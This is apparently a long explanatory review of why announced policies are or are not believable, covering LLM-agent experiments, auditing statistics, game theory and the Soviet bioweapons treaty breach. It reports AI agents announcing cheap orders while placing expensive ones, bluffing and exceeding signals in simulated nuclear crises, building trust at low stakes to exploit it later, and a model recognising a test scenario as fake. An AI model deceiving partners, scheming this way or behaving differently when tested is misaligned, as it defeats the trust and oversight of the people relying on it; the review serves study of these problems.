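Groups of GPT-5.2 and Claude agents ended up with equal payoffs. About nine in ten of these agents began by announcing a cheap order and then placing an expensive one. By the fourth round, according to Shi and colleagues, they were announcing their expensive orders truthfully, and trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0 although nobody was earning more. The change to truthful announcements seems to have happened mainly where Claude was in the majority, since in groups of four GPT-5.2 agents and one Claude agent, the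 GPT-5.2 agents still deceived the group 66 per cent of the time over the whole game.

Whichever explanation is right, a model's behavior among copies of itself is a poor guide to how it will do among other models, which matters to anyone who combines models from different companies. Five Llama agents did better at this game than five agents of either other model, but a single Llama agent among other models did worst.

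### Signals in simulated nuclear crises

An agent can also mislead by understating how far it will go. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crises totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, publicly signaled what it would do, and privately chose an action. It picked from 30 verbal options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Each option had a hidden score from −95 to 1,000, and Payne counted an action as matching the signal if their scores were within 50 points of each other.

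| Model | Matched its signal (per cent) | Went further (per cent) | Held back (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 24.2 | 25.8 |

Claude's actions matched its signals more often when the stakes were low. Of its actions that scored below 200, 84 per cent matched the signal. Between 200 and 500, 27 per cent matched and 70 per cent went further than Claude had signalled. Above 500, 40 per cent matched and 60 per cent went further. In one game, Claude signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and then threatened to destroy cities. Payne sees this pattern as a deliberate strategy of building trust while little is at stake and exploiting it later.

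Some of this pattern may come from the scoring. Low on the scale, the options are so close together that a leader who signals a formal protest (3) and then sends troops across the border (50) counts as keeping its word. From 250 to 950, neighbouring options are at least 100 points apart, so going one step further counts as a mismatch. Sorting by action also matters, because an extreme action has many options below it and few above, so any mismatch is likely to look like an overshoot. The averages over all turns avoid this second problem and still support a difference between the models. Claude's actions scored 27 points above its signals, and GPT-5.2's scored 8 points below.

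GPT-5.2 was restrained in crises without a deadline and lost all four of those it played against other models. It won six of eight with a deadline. In one of these, it was losing to Gemini as the end approached:

| Turn | Signal | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) | The same (175) |
| 18 | Threaten a nuclear strike (350) | Conventional assault (80) |
| 19 | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) | The same (725), which an accident raised to all-out nuclear war (1,000) |

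Gemini had noticed that GPT-5.2 often did less than it signalled, and on turn 19 Gemini predicted a conventional offensive. Payne describes the strike as GPT-5.2 turning its reputation into a weapon, but leaves open whether this was intentional. GPT-5.2's last signal was true, so if it deceived Gemini, it did so through its earlier bluffs, which made a real threat look like another bluff.

The simulation's accident rule also explains the most extreme outcomes attributed to GPT-5.2. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally moving one to three steps up the scale, and only the model that took the action knew this was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident, after choosing options that scored 725 and 950. Only Gemini ever chose all-out nuclear war deliberately. Payne lists GPT-5.2's action on turn 19 as 1,000, which is the score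 after an accident. If the match rates also use scores from after accidents, they understate how honest the models were.

Unlike the announcements in the other experiments, these signals reached the rival only on the following turn, so a signal could not mislead the rival about the move it accompanied. It could only affect how the rival judged later moves.

The models also announced conditional policies, stating what they would do if the rival took some step. Payne counted 285 such threats, and the rival backed down on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34, with similar success, although GPT-5.2 often failed to follow through. If a threat works, the sender never has to carry it out, so these figures can't show how many of the successful threats were sincere.

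### Promises that fail for other reasons

Several experiments from the second half of 2026 suggest that agents also break their word when they have nothing to gain by it. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examines agents that apologise and then say what they will do next. In some exchanges they kept their word. Gemini said it would cooperate in the next round, GPT-5.5 said it wanted to rebuild trust, and mutual cooperation followed in both cases. In another exchange, Claude proposed mutual cooperation and then defected while its partner cooperated. In a further case, however, Claude described the option that meant defection as cooperation. An agent that confuses the two options can break a promise while believing it is keeping it. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common either kind of failure is.

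An agent may also drop a promise because somebody tells it to. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests this in a simulated workplace, where an agent has promised something to one colleague and another tries to cancel it. Larger models, and those that reason at length before answering, dropped the promise when anyone directly told them to. Smaller models tended to keep it even after the colleague they had made it to released them. The messages were scripted, but the result suggests that obedience can look like bad faith to the colleague relying on the promise.

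*Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes promises an agent could keep from those its setup makes impossible to keep. For example, an assistant with no memory between conversations might promise to check back tomorrow. Such a promise harms the recipient as much as a lie would, even if the agent doesn't plan to break it.

Market simulations more closely resemble the settings where companies might use such agents. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), 18 agents trade for 200 rounds. Each can make one of three goods cheaply but needs the other two, so it has to trade with agents that may cheat it. Agents negotiate privately with their neighbours and can also broadcast warnings to the whole market, though they risk retaliation if they do. The paper assumes that agents give up nothing by making promises in ordinary language and that nobody can verify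 those promises.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), four firms set prices and cannot communicate, but each writes itself a plan of up to 40 words for the next period. An agent has no reason to misstate a plan that only it will read, so comparing these plans with the prices that follow would show how often agents depart from sincere intentions. That rate would be a useful baseline for judging how many broken announcements are deceptive.

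### How far the results reach

In most of these experiments, the models are told to pursue a payoff. Shi and colleagues instruct each agent to maximise its outcome, and remind it before it acts that its choice is private and determines its real payoff. The prompts don't define an announcement as a promise, so an agent that breaks an announcement with no direct effect on payoffs may just be following instructions. In the crisis simulation, the prompt describes one of the two leaders as cunning and unpredictable, and some scenarios include a warning that defeat will destroy the state. Payne had each model play both leaders and found that the differences between models persisted, so the role can't explain those differences, but it may have increased bluffing overall.

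This objection has limits, because a company might well tell an agent to get the best deal it can, and the results are relevant to agents with similar instructions. They are weaker evidence of what the same models would do if an employer asked them to negotiate honestly or gave no instruction either way.

The written plans may also not reflect what drove the models' actions. Payne required the models to write their analysis before choosing, so the analysis could at least have affected the choice. Even so, GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that its rival was taking advantage of its restraint and then chose restraint again. Experimenters could learn more by altering a plan before the model acts and checking whether the action changes.

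Agents that can speak freely, rather than having to name one action, may make announcements too vague to be clearly kept or broken. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which some players secretly try to eliminate the rest. Agents running on the Llama 3.2 model deceived mainly through vague or evasive statements and seldom through outright falsehoods, and this rarely helped them win. These agents had hidden roles and did not announce plans, so the comparison is loose, but the result suggests that counting broken announcements would miss much of the deception in ordinary conversation.

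Some of the samples are also small. GPT-5.2's change of behaviour under a deadline was seen in only a handful of games, and the crises with deadlines differed from the others in more than the deadline. Stronger models have since succeeded the ones in the main experiments, and it is not obvious whether the rates have risen or fallen. Taylor and Bergen's correlation suggests that better reasoners will lie more when it benefits them. But better reasoners may also avoid lies that gain them nothing, which Llama apparently failed to do, or lies that the other agents will remember in the next round.

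## Why is it hard to check whether an agent will follow its announced policy?

In most of the experiments with language-model agents, each announcement named one action, so anyone could compare it with what the agent did next. A policy is harder to check because it is a rule for many situations, and the recipient sees only the actions it produces in the situations that arise. Two very different rules can produce the same actions for a long time. If the agent is a computer program, the recipient may be able to read its source code, but most recipients can judge an agent only by its past actions.

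### Randomised policies

Suppose a customs inspector announces that it will open half of all shipments, chosen by coin toss, but opens only 40 per cent. No single action contradicts the announcement, because the inspector would open some shipments and leave others closed at either rate. To catch the lie, an importer has to count how many shipments are opened and compare that share with the announced half.

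Each shipment is weak evidence. The inspector is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times as likely to open it at the announced rate as at the real one, and 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 times as likely to leave it closed. Statisticians take the logarithms of these ratios and average them, assuming the announcement is true. The result is the *divergence* between the two policies:

*D* = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) ≈ 0.020.

The unit is the *nat*, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A theorem called Stein's lemma, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* (2016) explains, connects the divergence to the number of observations, *n*. If the importer fixes its chance of accusing an honest inspector, its chance of missing a dishonest one shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−*nD*). To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, it needs about

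*n* ≈ ln(1/0.05)/*D* ≈ 3.0/0.020 ≈ 150 shipments.

This is only a rule of thumb. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) point out in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that such results describe what happens as the number of observations grows without limit, and guarantee nothing about any particular number. Here the rule underestimates how many shipments are needed. After 150 shipments, an importer that accepts a 5 per cent risk of accusing an honest inspector will still miss a dishonest one about 20 per cent of the time. It needs about 265 shipments to get both risks down to 5 per cent. Smaller lies are much harder to catch. If the real rate is 45 per cent, the divergence falls to about 0.005, and even the rule's low estimate is 600 shipments.

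These figures also assume that the inspector follows the same rule throughout, but it might open half of the first 265 shipments and a smaller share after that. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with operating logs, where logs from one policy can leave an auditor arbitrarily uncertain about another policy that behaves very differently.

This uncertainty hurts honest senders too. Suppose an importer gains 1 by mislabelling a shipment that stays closed and loses 1 if the inspector opens it. Opening half of all shipments is just enough to deter the importer, and the inspector doesn't want to open more than it has to. But nearly half the time, an importer that has watched 150 shipments will by chance have seen fewer than 75 opened, and it will then cheat. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) proves that most games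 in which the two sides' interests are not directly opposed have this weakness if the sender's ideal policy is random. The sender does better with a slightly safer policy. If the inspector opened 55 per cent of shipments, the importer would make this mistake only about one time in ten.

Muthukumar and Sahai also show that a sender can gain only a little by exploiting a recipient's uncertainty about its policy, but their proof assumes that the sender sticks to one policy while the recipient watches.

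### Clauses that seldom apply

The inspector also promises to open every shipment that arrives with a broken seal, which happens once in 1,000 shipments. An inspector that always ignores broken seals differs from an honest one only on those shipments. The divergence is −ln(0.999), or about 0.001, so the importer needs about 3.0/0.001 = 3,000 shipments to tell the two apart. This matches a direct calculation, since the chance that none of *n* shipments has a broken seal is 0.999^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3,000.

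An importer needs only one shipment with a broken seal to catch an inspector that always ignores broken seals, but it needs more to catch an inspector that ignores them occasionally. If the inspector promised to open half of the shipments with broken seals but actually opened 40 per cent, the importer would need about 150 such shipments to notice the difference, even by the optimistic rule. To see that many, it would have to watch 150,000 shipments in all.

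Medical researchers use the same arithmetic for side effects. If none of the *n* patients in a trial has a particular side effect, they can put an upper limit of 3/*n* on its rate, with 95 per cent confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that seeing no side effects does not mean that a drug has none. Similarly, an agent that follows its announced policy 3,000 times in a row may still break it once in 1,000 cases, or 1,000 times in a million.

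The number of cases a recipient must check also depends on its initial suspicion. Suppose a dishonest agent breaks its word in 1 per cent of cases, an honest one never does, and the recipient wants to misjudge which it faces no more than once in 1,000 times. If only one agent in 100 is dishonest, a clean record of about 230 cases is enough. If only one in 100 is honest, the recipient needs about 690. Pensia and colleagues use an example like this to show that the standard formula, which ignores initial suspicion, can give the wrong number.

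People who test AI systems run into these limits. In *PROBE* (2026), an automated auditor poses as a customer, and separate programs check whether an AI agent complied with each of twenty policies. The measured breach rates differed by more than a factor of ten across policies, partly because some policies applied much more often than others. A simple count of breaches would therefore mostly reflect the policies that come up every day, even if the agent broke a rarer one at every opportunity. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), earlier work that simulated real use also acknowledged that very rare behaviour is hard to measure by direct testing.

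Testers can partly get around this by measuring near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, instead of just recording whether it did. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they asked more questions, so they could forecast the results of asking up to 1,000 times as many. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that these forecasts tend to be too low if real use includes a rare kind of question that the test left out. This problem applies to any clause of a policy that never came up in testing.

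The importer could also break a seal on purpose to see how the inspector responds. This might require only one shipment instead of 3,000, but it works only if the inspector can't tell that it is a test. Some promises are too dangerous to test this way, such as a fire brigade's promise to come when there is a fire.

### Conditions that never arise

Suppose a guard announces, "I will fight anyone who tries this gate," and nobody tries it. A brave guard and a timid one would then have identical records, so no number of quiet nights would be enough to tell them apart. If a potential intruder thought at first that 80 per cent of guards were brave, it should still think so after ten years.

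An announced policy is hardest to check when it is a threat that works, because a successful threat prevents the situation that would test it. Promises can also go untested. An ally that promises help in a war may receive gratitude for decades without ever having to send troops.

The intruder could test the guard by trying the gate. With the payoffs used earlier, it gains 1 if the guard runs and loses 3 if the guard fights, so with 80 per cent of guards brave, the first attempt costs it 2.2 on average:

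0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2.

In return, the intruder learns whether to try again. Each later chance is then worth 0.2 on average, since the intruder will enter only if the guard turned out timid. The test is worthwhile if the intruder expects more than 11 later chances. However, a timid guard that foresees this has a reason to fight the first time, so even a test may not reveal what the guard would do on the tenth night.

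### Signals that a liar can copy

A sender can offer evidence besides its record, such as documents or references. This helps only if the evidence is harder for a dishonest sender to produce. If a liar can copy every signal of an honest sender, and do so more easily, the receiver can't use those signals to tell them apart. A promise that isn't self-signalling fails to convince for the same reason.

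*strategy stealing argument against ai dealmaking*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, applies this reasoning to deals between AI companies and their own systems. In its example, a company suspects that an AI system has harmful goals but wants it to do useful work, such as writing secure code. Someone proposes offering the system shares in the company, which it would receive if a panel of judges decided in ten years that it had followed its instructions. A colleague asks why they should really pay. The company controls what the system sees, so it could forge the contract and even train the system on invented reports of the company honouring similar deals.

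The argument has four premises:

1. For every honest deal, there is a fake one that the AI can't tell apart from it.
2. The AI therefore behaves the same way under both.
3. The fake deal costs the company less.
4. A company that can get the same behaviour for less should do so.

An honest deal is therefore never the company's best strategy. An AI that can work this out will distrust every offer, so fake deals stop working too. Both sides then lose what they could have gained from a real deal. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* treats this as a serious loss, because trade between people and AI systems could replace conflict that would leave everyone worse off.

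The second premise follows from the first, so it adds little. The first probably doesn't hold for every deal. One commenter on the post cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which an oddly placed "the" in an instruction about emails apparently helped the model recognise a scenario as fake. Another commenter suggests that an AI could ask for evidence that is hard to forge, for example by having the deal brokered by someone whose writing style it knows from training.

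The more of an AI's environment a company controls, the more easily it can fake a deal. If the company filters everything the AI reads, it can stage almost anything. If the AI browses the internet and works with outsiders, the company would have to fake all of that too. But spotting a clumsy fake is easier than recognising a genuine offer. An AI that has seen many invented scenarios may dismiss a real contract because something about it seems odd, so the evidence about Claude doesn't show that AIs would believe honest companies.

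Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes a way for an AI to tell honest offers from dishonest ones. A company would publicly reserve a string of characters for messages it had verified as honest, and block the string everywhere else. The AI would learn about this policy in training. But the string is only as reliable as the company's promise not to misuse it, and the AI may find that promise no easier to check than the original offer.

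The third premise looks obvious, since a forged contract saves the company the shares. But forgery has costs of its own. Let *E* be the value of the shares, *F* the cost of making the fake convincing, *δ* the chance that the AI sees through it, and *L* the company's loss if it does, perhaps because the AI secretly does bad work. The fake deal is cheaper only if

*F* + *δL* < *E*.

Suppose *E* is 10, *F* is 1 and *L* is 60. The fake costs 7 if the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, but 13 if it is 20 per cent. So the company should pay honestly once the chance is above 15 per cent.

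This objection depends on the one before it. If the AI can't tell a real deal from a fake one, *δ* is zero and the fake is cheaper whenever forging the evidence costs less than the shares. That is most likely when the offer is large, because forging a contract for a million shares takes little more work than forging one for a thousand. Redwood Research also suggests compensating AIs that were deceived and harmed as a result of helping. This would make deception more expensive, but only if the company kept that promise as well.

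The fourth premise leaves out everyone else who might learn of the deception, including later AI systems. A company that expects to make many deals has a reason to protect its reputation. But one commenter notes that the first deals would probably be small, and keeping small deals may be weak evidence that the company would keep a large one. The argument therefore doesn't hold for all deals, but it is a serious problem for a large, one-off offer to a system whose surroundings the company controls.

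### Deceit, a change of mind or a mistake

A recipient that sees an agent break its announced policy can't tell from that alone whether the agent lied, changed its mind or made a mistake. The recipient still has to judge which is most likely, because the right response depends on the reason. Clearer instructions may prevent another mistake, and a shorter delay between announcement and action gives the agent less time to change its mind, but neither helps if the agent never intended to follow the policy.

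A single broken promise is often weaker evidence of deception than it seems. Suppose that 10 agents in 100 are deceivers that break half their promises, and that the other 90 are honest but break 10 per cent of theirs by mistake. If each agent makes one promise, the deceivers will break 5 on average and the honest agents 9, so most broken promises will come from honest agents. Two broken promises in a row are stronger evidence. If each agent makes two promises, an average of 2.5 deceivers and 0.9 honest agents will break both, so an agent that breaks both is about 74 per cent likely to be a deceiver.

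The timing of breaches also helps distinguish deliberate breaches from mistakes. Mistakes should be spread fairly evenly, and some should hurt the agent that makes them. An inspector that fails to open shipments mainly when a rich importer is waiting is probably not just careless. But this pattern doesn't show whether the agent lied when it announced its policy or changed its mind later, because the same temptation can lead to either.

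A kept promise can be misleading too. Some agents, like Claude in Payne's simulated crises, build trust while the stakes are low and then depart from what they announced when the stakes are high. Until the stakes rise, a schemer of this kind has the same record as an honest agent. Small kept promises are still some evidence of honesty. If recipients gave no credit for them, schemers would have no reason to keep them, and keeping them would again be a sign of honesty. A sensible recipient therefore gives them some credit, but less than it would if it knew that the agent behaved the same way at all stakes.

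Recipients can sometimes protect themselves without working out the other agent's motive. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that can't follow its opponent's reasoning because the opponent thinks more steps ahead. The agent compares the opponent's behaviour with what it would expect from the kinds of opponent it knows. If the mismatch is too large, it stops relying on its beliefs and acts defensively, for example by refusing offers even when that leaves it worse off. This reduced exploitation in two simulated games. But Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a cleverer opponent can take this check into account, and that an oversensitive check will find deception where there is none.

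### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, ratified it in 1975. Members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents for offensive military purposes. Around the time it signed, Soviet leaders secretly decided to create a large new weapons programme based on genetic engineering. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that it became the largest and most advanced in the world and stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax.

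Other countries could see the Soviet signature on the treaty, the official statements that followed, and a network of research institutes and factories. Many of these belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as civilian. The negotiators had left inspections out of the treaty, so other countries had no right to inspect these sites. The main warning sign was an outbreak of anthrax in Sverdlovsk in 1979, after an accident at a military laboratory. Soviet officials covered up the cause for years, and one accident could not show how large the programme was.

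The buildings were ambiguous because the same equipment and skills can serve medicine or war. According to NTI, any country with large pharmaceutical and biotechnology industries presents this *dual-use* problem. Biopreparat's institutes also did some real civilian work, which supported the cover story. Depending on their clearance, some staff heard only about the civilian work and others about supposedly defensive research. At one institute with 4,200 employees, only about 30 had the clearance to know that the work was offensive.

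Watching such sites for longer would not have solved the problem. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the example of a guard that can stand at one visible post or at either of two hidden ones. Observers can learn how often the guard stands at the visible post, but not how it divides its time between the other two, so it can't build a reputation for that choice. A satellite could likewise show that a factory was busy, but not whether it was making vaccines or weapons.

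Honest agents also lose when others can't see what they do. In another of Conitzer's examples, an agent has four possible actions. It can earn 6.5 if observers can tell all four apart, 3.5 if they can only tell which of two pairs an action belongs to, and 2 if they can't tell any of them apart. A country that had really given up biological weapons would have had the same difficulty proving it to outsiders.

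The full extent of the programme emerged only after two people who had worked in it defected (Chas, 2022). Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, left for Britain in 1989, and Alibek, then known as Kanatjan Alibekov, left for the United States in 1992. Soviet leaders denied everything when Britain and the United States confronted them in 1990. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation and ordered the programme to stop.

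The defectors could explain what the programme did much better than why it existed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) identifies two main promoters, General Yefim Smirnov and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov. Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the leadership a memorandum in 1970 or 1971 that called for weapons based on the new biology. Pasechnik had never read the memorandum and described its contents from what friends had told him. Several scientists said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons research and saw it as a way to gain political power and steer money to scientists he favoured. Zilinskas thinks it likely that Ovchinnikov feared Soviet biology would fall even further behind the West, and stressed its military uses because that was the only quick way to win support. He could argue that the Americans would probably use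 genetic engineering to make new weapons.

Even the date of the decision is uncertain. Zilinskas places it between 1969 and 1971 in some passages and in about 1972 in others. The leaders were lying when they signed the treaty if they had already made the decision, but if they made it afterwards, they could in principle have changed their minds. Deceit is much more likely, because the country already had an older weapons programme and did not dismantle it on signing. But some of the diplomats who defended the treaty may have believed what they said, since very few people knew the truth.

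The defections did not permanently end the dispute over the Soviet programme. Zilinskas reports that since Vladimir Putin became president, senior Russian officials have again claimed that it was purely defensive. Russia's military biological institutes were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016.

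## What makes an announced policy believable?

A recipient that can't watch a sender closely may still have reason to trust it. The most familiar reason is that the sender will want to be trusted again.

### Reputation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose two agents play this game repeatedly, with probability *δ* of another round after each one. Both announce the policy "I will cooperate until you defect, and after that I will always defect."

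If both follow the policy, each expects 2 per round for an average of 1/(1 − *δ*) rounds. An agent that breaks its word gets 3 once and then 1 per round. Keeping the promise is at least as good if

2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which gives *δ* ≥ 1/2.

With *δ* = 0.8, keeping the promise is worth 10 and breaking it is worth 7. With *δ* = 0.3, breaking it is worth more, about 3.4 compared with about 2.9 for keeping it.

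More generally, suppose a breach gains the sender *g* now and loses it *ℓ* in every later round. The sender keeps its word if

*g* ≤ *ℓδ*/(1 − *δ*).

With *ℓ* = 1 and *δ* = 0.8, the right-hand side is 4. The promise therefore holds in ordinary rounds, where *g* is 1, but not in a round where breaking it would gain 5. If the recipient detects a breach only with probability *d*, the expected loss is multiplied by *d*, so the promise fails even in ordinary rounds once *d* is below 1/4. This makes reputation weak protection for randomised policies and for clauses that seldom apply, because their breaches are the hardest to spot.

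Repeated interaction doesn't make a promise to cooperate believable if both agents know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. Trust is possible when the future is long and its end uncertain, but even then, agents that expect each other to defect have no reason to cooperate.

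### A hostile sender with a clean record

A dishonest sender can build a good reputation in order to exploit it later. Crawford mentions Sobel's 1985 analysis, in which an "enemy" sender does this by first earning a reputation as the recipient's friend.

A small example shows why an enemy can gain more by telling the truth before it lies. A sender makes two announcements, the first with a stake of 1 and the second with a stake of 10. The recipient gains the stake if it acts on a true announcement, loses the stake if it acts on a false one, and gets nothing if it ignores the announcement. Friends always tell the truth. Enemies gain whatever the recipient loses and lose whatever the recipient gains. An enemy that lies in the first announcement gains only 1, because the recipient ignores it from then on. An enemy that tells the truth first loses 1 but then gains 10 by lying, so it waits until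 the second announcement to lie.

If 80 per cent of senders are friends, the recipient should act on both announcements, even though it knows that enemies lie in the second. Everyone tells the truth in the first announcement, so it doesn't help the recipient tell friends from enemies. But the second announcement is still true 80 per cent of the time, so acting on it gains the recipient 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average.

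If only 40 per cent of senders are friends, the recipient needs better evidence before it risks 10. In equilibrium, a third of the enemies lie at the first opportunity. Of every 100 senders, 40 friends and 40 enemies then have a clean record, so the recipient is indifferent about acting on the second announcement. It does so one time in five, which makes enemies indifferent between lying now and waiting. A clean record is some evidence of friendship here only because some enemies have already lied.

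The recipient can protect itself by splitting up the large stake. Suppose there are eleven announcements worth 1 each. An enemy would then lose 1 by telling the truth and could never gain more than 1 from a later lie, so it lies immediately. If 80 per cent of senders are friends, the recipient's average total rises from 7 to 8.6. But some stakes can't be split. An ally either sends troops during an invasion or doesn't, and the most patient contract-breakers in Diplomacy waited for such moments.

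### When lies have a price

Economists usually treat messages as costless, but a liar may be fined after an audit, have to falsify accounts, or dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) shows that such costs allow messages to convey information even when nearly everyone exaggerates.

Suppose a customs inspector has already decided what percentage of shipments to open, *t*, and would like importers to believe that the figure is 10 points higher. It announces *m*, and importers conclude that the true figure is *x*. The inspector wants to make

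(*x* − *t* − 10)² + *k*(*m* − *t*)²

as small as possible, where *k* is the price of lying. If there were no limits on what it could announce, there would be an equilibrium in which the inspector always overstates by 10/*k* points and importers subtract the same amount. With *k* = 2, an inspector that plans to open 30 per cent announces 35, and importers correctly infer 30.

The inspector gains nothing by exaggerating, but it would do worse if it stopped. If it announced 30, importers would infer 25, and its loss would rise from 150 to 225. It would also lose 225 if it announced 40, because the penalty for the larger lie would outweigh the benefit. If *k* were zero, nothing would limit the exaggeration.

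An inspector can't announce a rate above 100 per cent, so inspectors that open nearly everything have little room to exaggerate. Kartik proves that with an upper limit like this, some senders near the top always make the same announcements, however much they lose by lying. Senders lower down still reveal their true rates. As the loss from lying grows, announcements come close to the truth, and as it falls towards zero, more senders join the group at the top.

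Inflated announcements still mislead an importer that takes "35 per cent" literally, and they hurt a newcomer that tells the truth to people who expect exaggeration. The penalty for lying must also depend on how far the announcement is from the truth, so a fine works only if somebody can eventually find out what the inspector did.

Kartik's model is about facts, so it applies to a plan only if the sender can no longer change the plan. If the sender still can, a fine gives it a reason to carry out what it announced, as well as to be careful about what it announces. If breaking a promise gains the sender 1 and the chance of being caught is 20 per cent, any fine above 5 is enough to deter the sender from breaking it.

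### Giving up options

A sender can also make itself unable or unwilling to back out. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) discusses how a country can make a threat credible by committing itself to carrying it out. The country might stretch a "trip wire" across the enemy's path, so that any advance sets off the response, or make the response a matter of national honour. It might also hand the decision to whoever is most resolved to act.

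Having more options can make a threat weaker. A country that is ready to fight a limited war has a milder response available if the enemy attacks, so the enemy may doubt that it would resort to massive retaliation.

A commitment deters an intruder only if the intruder can see it. Suppose a timid guard gets 5 if nobody tries the gate, 0 if it runs away, and −4 if it has to fight. Most guards are timid, so intruders normally enter whatever the guard announces. If the guard locks itself in and the intruder can see the lock, the intruder expects a fight and stays away, so the guard gets 5. If the intruder can't see the lock, it enters anyway, and the guard has to fight and gets −4 when it could have run away and got 0. A timid guard would therefore never lock itself in unseen. Shouting "I have locked the door" doesn't help, because a guard that hadn't locked itself in would shout the same thing.

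A commitment can also backfire when it works as designed. Schelling points out that a threat of all-out retaliation gives an enemy that decides to defy it every reason to begin with an all-out attack. The enemy must also believe that it will be safe if it complies, or it may strike first out of fear. A trip wire also sets off retaliation whether the enemy crosses it in an invasion or by mistake.

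### Contracts and mediators among language models

Two agents can also have a third party enforce their promises, and Tewolde and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. Under a *contract*, players agree on payments that depend on what they do. In their prisoner's dilemma, for example, a contract could require a player that defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2. The defector would be left with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player would do better to cooperate whatever the other did. A *mediator* is a third party that publishes its full plan in advance and acts for any player that delegates to it. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player that delegates alone.

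The experimenters had six language models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. They compared contracts and mediators with two forms of reputation. The models wrote and voted on the proposals for contracts and mediators. In the first form of reputation, repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds. In the second, players changed partners every round but saw their new partner's recent record, either alone or with the records of that partner's earlier partners.

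The first column of figures shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average. The second shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Average (per cent) | After selection (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Changing partners, longer histories | 23 | – |
| Changing partners, partner's record only | 32 | – |
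| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

In theory, a patient enough player can sustain full cooperation under any of these arrangements, but the results differed widely between them. The models seem to have particular trouble using reputation. When partners changed, the models cooperated less with players that had just cooperated than with players that had no record. They also cooperated more in that setting when further rounds were less likely, although this should make betrayal more tempting. So the condition on *δ* describes what would be rational for these agents better than it describes what they do.

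Contracts and mediators did well partly because nobody could break them. The models still had to choose good terms and accept them, but after that they no longer needed to trust one another. In practice, agents would need a court, a platform or some software to enforce the terms, and they would have to trust that enforcer instead. A contract can also divide the gains unevenly. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 per cent of what it would have gained by moving from mutual defection to full cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 56 per cent, although its results varied widely.

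### Programs that read each other

If the agents are computer programs, each might check the other's policy by reading its code. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* in 2004 for a set of such programs that no player can gain by replacing. The basic trick is older. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces it to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it goes as follows:

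1. Each player submits the program "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect."
2. Each program receives the other's code and compares it with its own.
3. The two match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2.
4. If one player submits anything else, the remaining program finds a difference and defects. The player that switched then gets 1 at most, so switching doesn't pay.

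Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. The weakness is that each program cooperates only with an identical one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

A more flexible program looks for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none within a set length. No opponent can exploit this program, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the opponent will too. Two copies of the program cooperate with each other if the length limit is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Let *X* be the statement "both copies cooperate". If *X* has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes *X* true.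 *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic, is roughly that a system that can prove "if *X* is provable, then *X* is true" can also prove *X*. So a proof of *X* exists, and both programs find it.

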